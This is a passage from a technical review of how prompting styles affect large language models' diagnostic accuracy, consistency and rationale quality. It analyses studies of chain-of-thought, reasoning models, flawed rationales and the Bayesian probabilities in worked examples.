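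The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues had the model question a simulated patient for up to eight turns and choose from 49 possible diseases. The same language model played the patient, using a profile of symptoms. In the main test, all 200 patients started with a cough, like the patients in the two worked examples. The benefit grew to 18% in patients who started with breathlessness or a runny nose, so the model was not just copying the diseases in the examples. A physician read 40 pairs of dialogues without knowing which prompt had produced which, and judged the questions from the differential diagnosis prompt more useful in 35. This supports the view that the list helped by guiding the search for evidence, which the Stanford test did not require.

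Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, found that a structured prompt improved accuracy even when the model was given all the evidence. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. The baseline prompt asked it to work step by step from a differential diagnosis to the most likely disease. In a two-step version, the model first summarized the case under categories such as past illnesses, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings, then made the diagnosis using both the summary and the original text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with the baseline prompt to 60.6% with the two-step version.

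In one case, a patient with a brain disorder had a history of a rash that doctors had diagnosed as an acute neutrophilic dermatosis, one of a group of skin conditions that includes Sweet's syndrome. The correct answer was neuro-Sweet disease, in which Sweet's syndrome affects the brain. With the baseline prompt, the model chose neuro-Behçet's disease and did not list neuro-Sweet disease. With the two-step prompt, it connected the rash to Sweet's syndrome and noted that the patient had none of the mouth or genital ulcers typical of Behçet's disease, a kind of reasoning missing from the Stanford examples.

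The average gain was small, however. The two-step prompt corrected 27 of the baseline's wrong diagnoses but got 14 wrong that the baseline had right (p = 0.042). The team made three comparisons between prompts without correcting for the number of tests, and this result would have missed the threshold of 0.017 under the Bonferroni correction that the Stanford team used. The evidence is stronger for the three most likely diagnoses, which included the correct disease in 70.5% of cases with two steps and 66.5% with the baseline (p = 0.005). When the model saw only its own summary, accuracy fell back to 56.2%, so the summary could not replace the original text. Unlike the baseline, the first step also told the model that it was an experienced radiologist, which may have contributed to the gain.

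Sonoda and colleagues' prompt organises the evidence without imposing a style of reasoning. This fits the Stanford team's experience during development, when GPT-3.5 did best with prompts that did not specify the individual steps.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, came closer to testing clinical intuition with two prompts based on psychological theories of how people decide under uncertainty. One follows recognition-primed decision-making, in which an experienced person recognises a familiar kind of situation, recalls the usual response and imagines whether it would work. The other follows data-frame theory, in which a person forms an initial interpretation and revises it when details don't fit. The researchers gave ten OpenAI models 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online and asked whether each person needed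 emergency care, a non-urgent appointment or only self-care. They ran every combination of model, prompt and case ten times.

Average accuracy was 63.3% with a plain request, 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt. Both gains were statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 13 self-care cases, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% and 24.6% respectively. With the plain request, the models recommended a doctor for almost everyone, and they did so somewhat less often with the new prompts.

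With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy on self-care cases rose from zero to 43.8%, but its accuracy on people who needed an appointment fell from 90% to 83.3%. A model can therefore recommend self-care more often without getting better at judging who needs a doctor. Across all ten models, however, accuracy on people who needed an appointment hardly changed, so the prompts probably did more than make the models recommend self-care more often.

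With the plain prompt, models only had to give a classification, and the study did not test an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, so it can't separate the benefit of these theories from the benefit of reasoning in general. Kopka and Feufel point out that models with built-in reasoning improved too. OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 70.7% with the plain prompt to 75.1% and 76.2% with the other two. But the newest models they tested did not improve. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.0% with the plain prompt and 53.1% and 51.8% with the others, and it almost never recommended self-care with any of the three. Kopka and Feufel suspect that this version tends more strongly to recommend professional care and that the prompts could not change this.

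### Prompting models that already reason

Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5.2 Thinking generate a chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the user asks for one. Telling them to reason step by step should therefore add less, and in most of the clinical evidence it does.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, asked models to find and grade 22 kinds of complication in the records of surgical patients. They added a field requiring the model to write its reasoning before its conclusion. General models improved significantly, several with p < 0.001, while reasoning models showed only marginal gains that were not significant.

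Asking a model to reason can also make its answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. A simple instruction to work step by step lowered the average scores of 82 models and raised those of the other 13 by at most 2.2 points. The strongest models lost the least, with drops of 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

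These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues because the tasks were different. Many of the 87 tasks involved extracting a term from a record, assigning a code or producing text that resembled a reference answer. Deliberation adds little to such tasks, but deciding whether a patient meets the criteria for a complication takes several steps. The Stanford questions are closer to this kind of task, so the losses that Wu, Xie and colleagues measured may not apply to diagnosis.

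They also found that the loss from reasoning grew with its length. Long reasoning often indicates a hard case, so they compared the two prompts on the same cases. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from roughly 5 percentage points for the cases with the shortest reasoning to 15 for those with the longest. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. A doctor might therefore be wary of a long rationale that mentions little of the patient's record, though the correlation does not show that shortening the text would help.

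Among models without built-in reasoning, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting depends on size. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026) found that, compared with direct answers, chains of thought lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3 on medical questions from 34.6% to 27.7% in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 44.1% to 40.2% in the 4-billion version, but raised it by 3.1 points in the 27-billion version. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had seen benefits only at around 100 billion parameters, so smaller models have since become able to use the method. GPT-3.5 also did worse with the more demanding Stanford prompts, which fits the pattern that a weaker model can do worse when it has to write more.

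Voting sometimes helped much more than reasoning alone. Taking a majority vote over five chains of thought raised the accuracy of MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma, from 61.7% to 76.9%. The same procedure added only 2.8 points for the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The Stanford study did not use voting with GPT-4, and for some models voting would have made a bigger difference than any of the five prompts.

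Prompts can also change how errors are spread across patients. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between patients of different race or sex with basic prompts, and none with chain-of-thought prompts. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the models were equally accurate for everyone, because the number of significant differences depends on sample size as well as on bias.

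*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one experiment in which telling seven leading models to act as an expert raised their accuracy on a dental guideline from 83.6% to 90.0%. But changing the prompt could not make up for clinical knowledge that a model lacked.

### Whether the answer stays the same

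Accuracy is an average over many cases, but a doctor with one patient also needs to know whether the model would give the same answer if she asked again or asked for a different style of reasoning. The Stanford team recorded only one GPT-4 response to each question and prompt, so its results can't show this.

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran each of the same five prompts 100 times per case on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, a very small open model. They used the 518 Stanford examination questions and 90 cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose. The network's cases are not public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The study produced 912,000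 outputs in total.

Shyr and colleagues follow the US Food and Drug Administration in defining repeatability as agreement between runs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions, which here are the five prompts. They measured both in two ways, by the meaning of the text and by the model's certainty about each word.

To compare meanings, they used a separate program that converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For R runs with vectors e₁ to e_R, semantic repeatability is the average cosine over all pairs of runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

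S = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ), summed over all pairs r < s

semantic repeatability = (S + 1) / 2

Suppose GPT-4 answers the question about the 80-year-old woman three times, diagnosing fat embolism in the first two responses and a blood clot in the lung in the third. Real vectors have many dimensions, but suppose these responses become the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0.96 for the first and second responses, 0.60 for the first and third, and 0.80 for the second and third. They average about 0.79, which gives a rescaled score of about 0.89.

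A high score does not guarantee that the diagnoses agree, as in this invented example, where one in three is different. The measure covers the whole response, and most of a rationale may repeat the same findings even when the diagnosis changes.

To measure semantic reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues average the 100 vectors from each prompt and compare the five averages in the same way. Averaging removes the variation between runs and leaves the differences between prompts. Some of those differences are intended, since a Bayesian rationale should read differently from an analytic one.

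The other two measures use entropy, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. Two runs may both print "meningitis" even though the model gave that word nearly all the probability in one run and split it among several diseases in the other. Internal repeatability is the average entropy over all positions and runs, reversed and rescaled so that a higher score means less uncertainty. Internal reproducibility compares this average between prompts and is highest when it is the same for all five.

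Neither entropy measure compares the words the model chose in different runs, so both are better read as measures of uncertainty than of agreement. A model could name one disease with the analytic prompt and another with the Bayesian prompt and still get a perfect score for internal reproducibility, as long as its average uncertainty was the same.

GPT-4's responses were most similar to each other in meaning when it was given the Bayesian prompt, on both sets of cases. The Bayesian prompt was also its least accurate in the Stanford results, at 72%. Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility. All three models varied less between prompts on the undiagnosed-disease cases than on the examination questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases leave a model fewer plausible things to write, or that a model uses more generic reasoning when it has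 no memorised patterns to apply. The undiagnosed-disease cases were also longer and more detailed, and the study did not test these explanations against each other.

The team used the Stanford doctors' grades for GPT-4 to test whether consistency could identify correct diagnoses. Repeatability differed significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases for only one of the five prompts, the intuitive prompt, where GPT-4 showed less uncertainty about its words in the cases it had diagnosed correctly (p < 0.001). Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy.

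This test could miss a real association because it compares grades for the single responses that the Stanford team collected in 2023 with consistency scores from 100 new runs. GPT-4 may have missed a diagnosis in the original response but found it in most of the new ones. Grading the new responses would give a clearer answer.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake. Kopka and Feufel measured agreement between their ten runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two sets of ratings. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1's agreement was almost perfect, at 0.963, and its accuracy was 64.4%. With the recognition-primed prompt, agreement fell to 0.777 and accuracy rose to 72.7%. GPT-4.1's advice with the plain prompt was very consistent partly because it never recommended self-care, which meant it got all 13 self-care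 cases wrong in every run.

Patel tested a different kind of consistency, whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients. Expert doctors are thought to use reusable patterns for common problems, such as chest pain, to decide which findings to look for and which diseases to compare. Patel collected 750 explanations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 50 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. A program turned each explanation into a network of findings and diagnoses, with links showing which findings supported or counted against each disease.

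Explanations of clinically similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.472 for explanations of dissimilar cases. One of the three prompts told the models to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis against the evidence and then defend or revise it. With this prompt, the models wrote about a third more reasoning that distinguished one disease from another, but their explanations of similar cases did not become more alike.

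The method may have understated consistency, because when the program processed the same explanation twice, the medical content of the two networks overlapped by only 0.43. Patel also had no doctors' explanations for comparison. Still, Patel warns that checking one representative case may not reveal how the model will reason about the next similar patient.

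## Whether flaws in the explanation reveal a wrong diagnosis

Savage and colleagues at Stanford proposed that doctors check the facts and logic of the model's rationale before deciding whether to trust its diagnosis. They warned that a model may produce false reasoning at any time, and that a sound rationale does not guarantee a right answer.

Savage and colleagues first proposed this in their preprint without testing whether errors are more common in rationales for wrong diagnoses. They added a test to the journal version.

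### The review of 100 rationales

Two of the study's senior physicians read the first 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote with the differential diagnosis prompt and counted the inaccurate or illogical statements. They could not see the question, the official answer or the grade, much like a doctor who reads a model's assessment without having examined the patient. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. Rationales for wrong answers averaged 0.82 errors, compared with 0.11 for right answers.

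The two figures for right answers contradict each other, because if 18% of the rationales contain at least one error, the average must be at least 0.18 errors per rationale. The paper doesn't state how many of the 100 answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy of 78% with this prompt suggests about 22, but 17 is the only number below 34 that gives both the 65% and the 0.82 for wrong answers after rounding (11 flawed rationales with 14 errors in total). If there were 17, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% is about 41% to 83%.

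Savage and colleagues also published seven wrong answers with the errors pointed out. One patient was a 15-year-old girl with fever and confusion after a camping trip on which she swam in a lake. The correct answer was herpes simplex virus, but GPT-4 blamed *Naegleria fowleri*, an amoeba that lives in warm fresh water. It introduced the organism as a virus and called it an amoeba in the next sentence. A doctor could notice this contradiction without knowing anything else about the girl.

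Other errors are a matter of judgement. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed the woman who caught histoplasmosis in Mississippi, but it also listed tuberculosis as a possibility because her mother took methotrexate, a drug that can weaken the immune system. A strict reviewer would object that the drug affects the mother's immunity, not the daughter's, though a more lenient one might accept the reasoning because the mother could have developed tuberculosis and passed it on. The paper doesn't report how often its two reviewers agreed.

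### How far a flaw should change a doctor's mind

A flaw in the rationale can be treated like a positive medical test, with a wrong answer as the disease. Suppose GPT-4 answers 1,000 questions with 78% accuracy and the two percentages from the review hold.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rationales | 220 | 780 | 22% |
| Flawed rationales | 65% of 220 = 143 | 18% of 780 = 140 | 143/283, about 50% |
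| Clean rationales | 77 | 640 | 77/717, about 11% |

A flaw has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.18, or about 3.6, and a clean rationale has one of 0.35/0.82, or about 0.43. Both are modest, since doctors usually look for a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 before they treat a test result as close to decisive.

If a doctor rejected every answer with a flawed rationale, 89% of the remaining answers would be correct, compared with 78% of all answers. But she would discard 140 correct answers along with 143 wrong ones. A flaw in the rationale is therefore a better reason to recheck the diagnosis than to reject it.

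The uncertainty in the review also affects these results. If the average of 0.11 errors per right answer is correct and the 18% is not, at most 11% of right answers had a flawed rationale, and an answer with a flawed rationale would have at least a 62% chance of being wrong. The chance that an answer with a clean rationale is wrong would barely change. It depends more on the share of wrong answers with flawed rationales, reported as 65%, and ranges from about 6% to 17% across that figure's likely confidence interval.

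A rationale without flaws is much less reassuring on harder cases. With the differential diagnosis prompt, GPT-4 got 34% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases right, which would mean 660 wrong answers in 1,000. If 65% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones again had flawed rationales, that would be 429 wrong answers and 61 right ones, so an answer with a flawed rationale would have an 88% chance of being wrong. The remaining 231 wrong answers and 279 right ones would have rationales without flaws, so about 45% of the answers in that group would still be wrong.

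This second calculation assumes that the error rates do not depend on how hard the case is, which the Stanford team did not test. Long cases give a model more opportunities to make a mistake, so both rates could rise. But when the true disease is rare, a model can argue for a more common one without making any medical errors, which would lower the 65%. Either way, a doctor needs to know how often the model is wrong on cases like hers before she can interpret a rationale without errors.

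### Errors that the rationale does not show

The reviewers did not see the question, so they could not notice when GPT-4 had misread a finding. In one published example, a man with hepatitis C and signs of advanced liver disease had failing kidneys. His urine contained 12 mmol of sodium in 24 hours, which is low and fits hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease. GPT-4 described the sodium as comparatively high and diagnosed acute tubular necrosis, damage to the kidney itself. Its rationale doesn't include the measured value. A reader without the laboratory results would find the inference logical, because high urine sodium does point towards tubular necrosis.

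GPT-4 can also leave out a finding. A 17-year-old boy had knee pain that was worse at night and during sports. GPT-4's rationale mentioned the pain during sports but omitted the pain at night, and it diagnosed Osgood-Schlatter disease, a common cause of knee pain in active teenagers. The correct answer was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer for which pain at night is a warning sign. The rationale's one visible error was presenting two abnormal blood tests as typical of Osgood-Schlatter disease. Without that error, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

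Invented findings are just as hard to detect. In its Bayesian rationale for the Mississippi case, GPT-4 stated that the woman's condition had not improved with her inhaler and raised the probability of histoplasmosis from 25% to 30%. The question mentions only that she uses an inhaler for asthma.

A doctor with access to the chart could catch all three kinds of error, so she would probably find more flaws than the Stanford reviewers did. But as the inhaler example shows, she would also find more flaws in explanations of correct diagnoses, so finding a flaw would not necessarily be a better sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

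Misreading may be fairly uncommon in examination questions. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 253 wrong answers that recent models gave on Spanish specialty examinations for health professionals. Anthropic's Claude Opus attributed 39.1% of them mainly to gaps in knowledge, 26.9% to faulty reasoning and only 5.1% to a misread case. No clinician validated these labels, and a second Claude model agreed with them only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.43). Claude Opus also attributed 4.7% of the "wrong" answers to a problem with the question or its official answer, and in those cases a rationale with no apparent flaws might be right.

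Experts can also accept the rationale for a wrong diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) collected GPT-4's answers to 5,072 MedQA questions, with explanations that averaged 260 words and also covered the rejected options. GPT-4 chose the wrong option 919 times. According to *How GPT-4 fails in medical tests and yet still convinces*, an account of the project by the research centre L3S, experts considered some of these errors "reasonable". When several diagnoses fit the evidence, a good argument for the wrong one may contain no false statements.

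The design of the Stanford review adds further uncertainty. The reviewers took the first 100 rationales instead of a random sample. Both had also helped to grade GPT-4's answers, so they may have remembered some of the cases. Each rationale ends with a diagnosis, so a reviewer who doubted it may have looked harder for mistakes. If so, part of the difference between 65% and 18% reflects the reviewers' own opinion of the diagnosis, which they could have formed without a rationale.

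The results also apply to only one style of rationale. Intuitive rationales are shorter, so they have fewer places for errors, and Bayesian rationales add numbers that a reviewer would have to judge separately.

### Flawed reasons for right answers

In a larger review, the graders could see everything. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. (This is a different team from the one that created MedQA.) The test used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that shows one or more medical images and offers five answer choices.

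Their prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image, then recall relevant medical knowledge that the question did not mention, and finally use both to reason step by step to an answer. Each part of the response went under its own heading so that graders could locate an error. The prompt also asked the model to be concise.

Nine physicians, each from a different field, had the official answer and explanation when they graded the responses. They gave each part one of three grades.

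| Part | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image comprehension | Identifies all key visual elements | Misses minor details that don't change the overall interpretation | Misses key elements, misreads the image or describes things that are not there |
| Recall of medical knowledge | Accurate, relevant and comprehensive | Minor inaccuracies or omissions | Wrong or missing knowledge |
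| Step-by-step reasoning | Logical, with support for each step | Skips steps, makes unsupported assumptions or has minor logical flaws | Severely flawed, leading to an incorrect conclusion |

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But for 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers, at least one part of the rationale was flawed. Image comprehension was flawed for 27.2% of the right answers, reasoning for 12.4% and recall for 8.9%. These add up to more than 35.5% because some rationales had more than one flawed part.

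In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye sign that looks similar but has a very different cause. The second flaw matters more in practice because a doctor uses the rationale to understand why the alternatives are wrong.

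The 35.5% figure counts serious and minor flaws together. The grading rules link the lowest reasoning grade to an incorrect conclusion, so a correct answer could hardly receive it. Most of the flawed reasoning behind correct answers was therefore presumably only partly wrong.

The rate is about twice the 18% in the Stanford review, and flaws in image comprehension account for much of the difference. Without them, between 12.4% and 21.3% of right answers had a flaw in reasoning or recall, depending on how many had both. The Stanford figure falls within that range, although the Stanford reviewers saw only the rationale.

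Jin and colleagues did not report how often wrong answers had flawed rationales, but their results still show that a flaw would be a weak warning of a wrong answer. GPT-4V gave about 169 right answers and 38 wrong ones, and about 60 of the right answers had a flawed rationale. Even if all 38 wrong answers had one too, only 38 of 98 flawed rationales, or 39%, would have accompanied a wrong answer. A doctor who rejected every answer with a flawed rationale would have lost about 60 right answers. The doctor might have needed some of them, because GPT-4V was right on 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians got wrong from memory.

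The graders did not always agree on what counted as a flaw. One physician graded each question, but other doctors also graded the 34 questions in general internal medicine. Agreement between graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.470 for image comprehension, 0.562 for recall and 0.698 for reasoning. Image comprehension had the lowest agreement and the most reported flaws, so its figure of 27.2% could have been quite different with other graders.

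Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations for its correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.917, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the nine physicians identically. Jin and colleagues suggest that finding flaws may take the same ability as answering the questions. If so, the proposed workflow works worst for the doctors who most need help, and it would probably work even less well without an official explanation to compare against. But there was only one physician per field, and GPT-4V may have made more mistakes in some fields than in others, so the correlation could reflect differences between fields rather than differences in skill.

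### Explanations of image questions in licensing examinations

*Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4V's explanations with experts' explanations. The study used 150 questions with images from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. A doctor with 35 years of experience, a nurse and a medical student chose between the two explanations for each question, without being told who had written them or whether GPT-4V's answer was correct.

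For the 95 questions GPT-4V answered correctly, the raters had no preference in 61 cases, preferred the expert's explanation in 19 and preferred GPT-4V's in 15. For the 55 it answered wrongly, they preferred the expert's explanation in 47 cases, had no preference in eight and never preferred GPT-4V's. The difference is clear, but the expert's explanation supported the correct answer, which weakened the blinding. When GPT-4V argued for another option, the raters could see that one of the two had to be wrong. A doctor using the Stanford workflow has no second explanation for comparison.

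The raters also judged whether each explanation was comprehensive, meaning that it covered all the evidence leading to its answer. They judged 75 of the 95 explanations for right answers comprehensive, but only four of the 55 for wrong answers. Of the comprehensive explanations, 5% (4 of 79) supported a wrong answer, compared with 72% of the others (51 of 71). On these figures, missing evidence would be a far better warning of a wrong answer than the false statements the Stanford reviewers counted. But raters who knew or suspected that an answer was wrong would have been reluctant to agree that the evidence led to it, which may account for much of the gap.

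Of the explanations for the 55 wrong answers, 42 misinterpreted the image, 25 contained a reasoning error and 10 included made-up information. In one reasoning error, GPT-4V diagnosed Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, because the patient had travelled within the last three months, although the disease usually develops 10 to 20 years after infection. Yang and colleagues did not look for these errors in explanations for right answers, so these counts can't show how well each kind of error separates wrong answers from right ones.

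They also ran a small perturbation test on a question that required telling bacterial pneumonia from pulmonary infarction, the death of lung tissue after a clot blocks its blood supply. GPT-4V correctly chose infarction and cited a wedge-shaped shadow at the edge of the lung on the X-ray, called a Hampton hump. When the researchers removed the X-ray, GPT-4V switched to pneumonia, though it still mentioned infarction as a possibility. The answer therefore depended on the image, as the explanation implied. To show that it depended on the Hampton hump in particular, they would have had to remove only that shadow.

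A model does not always react to a missing image this way. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that had not been supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The study found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images, so a doctor could not detect the problem by reading the rationale. She would have to look at the image herself or confirm that it had uploaded.

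### Error reviews of newer models

In models that came after GPT-4, flaws are still more common in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, from tests on 720 radiology cases with about eight images each. The researchers divided GPT-5's explanations into 6,425 steps and had GPT-5 itself judge whether each step was factually correct. Two medical experts checked 202 of the steps and agreed with the GPT-5 judge (kappa 0.84 and 0.70) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.82).

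The table gives the percentage of steps with each kind of error, calculated from the study's counts. A step can have more than one.

| Error | Steps behind right answers | Steps behind wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 15.2% | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| Misread or missed image evidence | 9.6% | 23.2% | 2.4 |
| Faulty reasoning | 4.3% | 16.5% | 3.9 |
| Misunderstood patient history | 1.4% | 5.5% | 4.0 |
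| Wrong medical knowledge | 2.3% | 10.7% | 4.6 |

Image errors were the most common, but they were the least useful for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Mistakes in medical knowledge were rarer but more useful for this purpose. This helps the Stanford workflow, because a doctor can check a medical fact without seeing the patient's scans.

A step's importance to the diagnosis mattered even more. Among the steps the judge marked as critical, 4.1% were false when the diagnosis was right and 25% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 6. A doctor would therefore do better to check the few claims on which the diagnosis rests than to count every error. But the judge was GPT-5, and a doctor reading an unfamiliar case might consider different steps critical.

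Checking whether a rationale contains any error is less useful when the rationale is long. GPT-5 wrote about nine steps per case. If each step behind a right answer had an independent 15.2% chance of being false, about 77% of right answers would come with at least one false step. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower this figure, but it would still be far above the 18% in the Stanford review. Doctors would then rarely see an error-free rationale, though one would be strong evidence that the answer was right.

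*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports an even closer relation between reasoning and diagnosis, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their scores across 3,033 combinations of case and model. However, reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's, and reasoning that leads to a different diagnosis can hardly do that. The correlation is partly a result of the scoring method, so it can't show that a doctor without the panel's reasoning would notice the errors.

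In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues found far fewer visible errors. They gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds and give a diagnosis in each. Claude Opus 4.6 then searched 1,008 reasoning texts from 17 of the models for eight kinds of error, such as contradictions, invented findings and settling on a diagnosis too early. It found at least one error in only 89 texts (8.8%). Yet across all 32 models, only 48.7% of diagnoses were fully correct in the first round and 41.6% in the last.

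If the 17 models performed about as well as the whole group, the judge found no error in the reasoning for at least five in six of their imperfect diagnoses. Many of these diagnoses were only incomplete, such as those that named the right disease without its genetic subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses made up 17.0% of the total in the first round and 11.6% in the last. The judge was another language model, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of its assessments.

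The low error rate depends on what counted as an error. Braitsch and colleagues left missed findings and incomplete investigations out of this analysis because they measured them elsewhere, and they judged each text against the information the model had at the time. In the last round, the models had obtained only about a quarter of the available results. A model could therefore reason correctly from too little evidence. A doctor who checked its facts and logic would find nothing wrong, and would have to ask which test was missing to catch the mistake.

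To show what a wrong answer typically looked like in the models they tested, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger Qwen model on the same question. Both explanations were fluent, confident and similar in length, but they differed on one anatomical fact, which decided the answer. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have accepted both. To find the wrong one, she would have had to know the anatomy or look it up.

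## Whether the probabilities in a Bayesian explanation are right

A doctor can check a Bayesian rationale more strictly than ordinary prose by comparing its numbers with published ones. The Stanford study did not make this comparison. Its graders marked only the final diagnosis, and its review of 100 rationales covered only the differential diagnosis prompt. The worked examples in the Bayesian prompt are a good place to start checking, since GPT-4 received them with every question.

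### Checking the fat embolism example

Under Bayes' rule, each finding F multiplies the odds of a disease D by its likelihood ratio, P(F | D) / P(F | no D), where the upright bar means "given". When F is a test result, the ratio depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative):

positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

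negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A test result with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. Many doctors avoid the arithmetic by using Fagan's nomogram, a 1975 chart described in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026). A straight line drawn from the pre-test probability through the likelihood ratio leads to the post-test probability.

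In the fat embolism example by Savage and colleagues, dividing the odds at each step by the previous odds gives the implied ratios.

| Step | Probability | Odds | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05% | 0.0005 | – |
| Petechiae | 5% | 0.053 | 105 |
| Confusion | 10% | 0.111 | 2.1 |
| Recent surgery | 60% | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The prompt cites no evidence for these numbers. According to *Prospective study examining the probability of cerebral fat embolism*, fewer than half of patients with the syndrome have the rash. A ratio of 105 would therefore require that fewer than 0.5% of comparable patients without fat embolism have it. That is possible, but the published frequencies are partly circular. Doctors often diagnose the syndrome with Gurd's criteria (summarised in *Blog and Podcast Watch*, a digest of posts on emergency medicine). The rash is one of the three major criteria,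 so patients who have it are more likely to be diagnosed.

The ratio of 2.1 for confusion is easier to believe. *Isolated and early-onset cerebral fat embolism syndrome in a multiply injured patient* cites a figure of 86% for cerebral changes among patients with fat embolism. The ratio then implies that about 41% of comparable patients without fat embolism are also confused, which is high but not absurd for 80-year-olds just after a general anaesthetic.

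Whether the surgery step is right depends on which patients the starting figure of 0.05% describes. If it describes hospital patients in general, a ratio of 13.5 is reasonable, because *Exertional fat embolism after hip joint replacement* reports that broken long bones and orthopaedic surgery account for up to 90% of cases. But 0.05% is close to the 0.07% that *Fat embolism syndrome: Never give up* (2025) reports for patients who have surgery after an injury. If the starting figure describes those patients, it already includes the surgery, and the final probability should have stayed at 10%.

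Other published rates are much higher. *Fat Embolism Syndrome: Evolving Perspectives on Diagnosis and Care* (2025) gives 2.9% for patients with one broken femur, and the rates in the studies listed in *Fat Embolism Syndrome – A Qualitative Review* range from 0.26% to 29%, depending on study design and criteria. With the prompt's ratios for petechiae and confusion, a starting probability of 0.07% leads to a final probability of 13%, and a starting probability of 2.9% leads to 87%. A doctor could defend either starting probability, so the 60% is much less certain than it looks.

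Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent within each group. Among patients with fat embolism, and separately among patients without it, one finding must not make another more likely. Otherwise the ratio for confusion has to take the rash into account:

P(confusion | petechiae, D) / P(confusion | petechiae, no D)

Sepsis, for example, can cause both petechiae and confusion. Patients who have petechiae but not fat embolism are therefore more likely to be confused than other patients, which moves the ratio towards 1. Surgery also makes confusion more likely, because anaesthetics and painkillers often confuse elderly people.

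The second worked example has the same weaknesses. The probability of Dressler syndrome starts at 0.01%. It rises to 5% with the ECG changes, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 526, and then to 10% with the scratching sound. Both findings come from the same inflamed sac around the heart, so they are not independent. The last step mistakenly assigns its 55% probability to a heart attack, so the example showed the models a calculation whose result did not determine the answer.

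### GPT-4 against 553 practitioners

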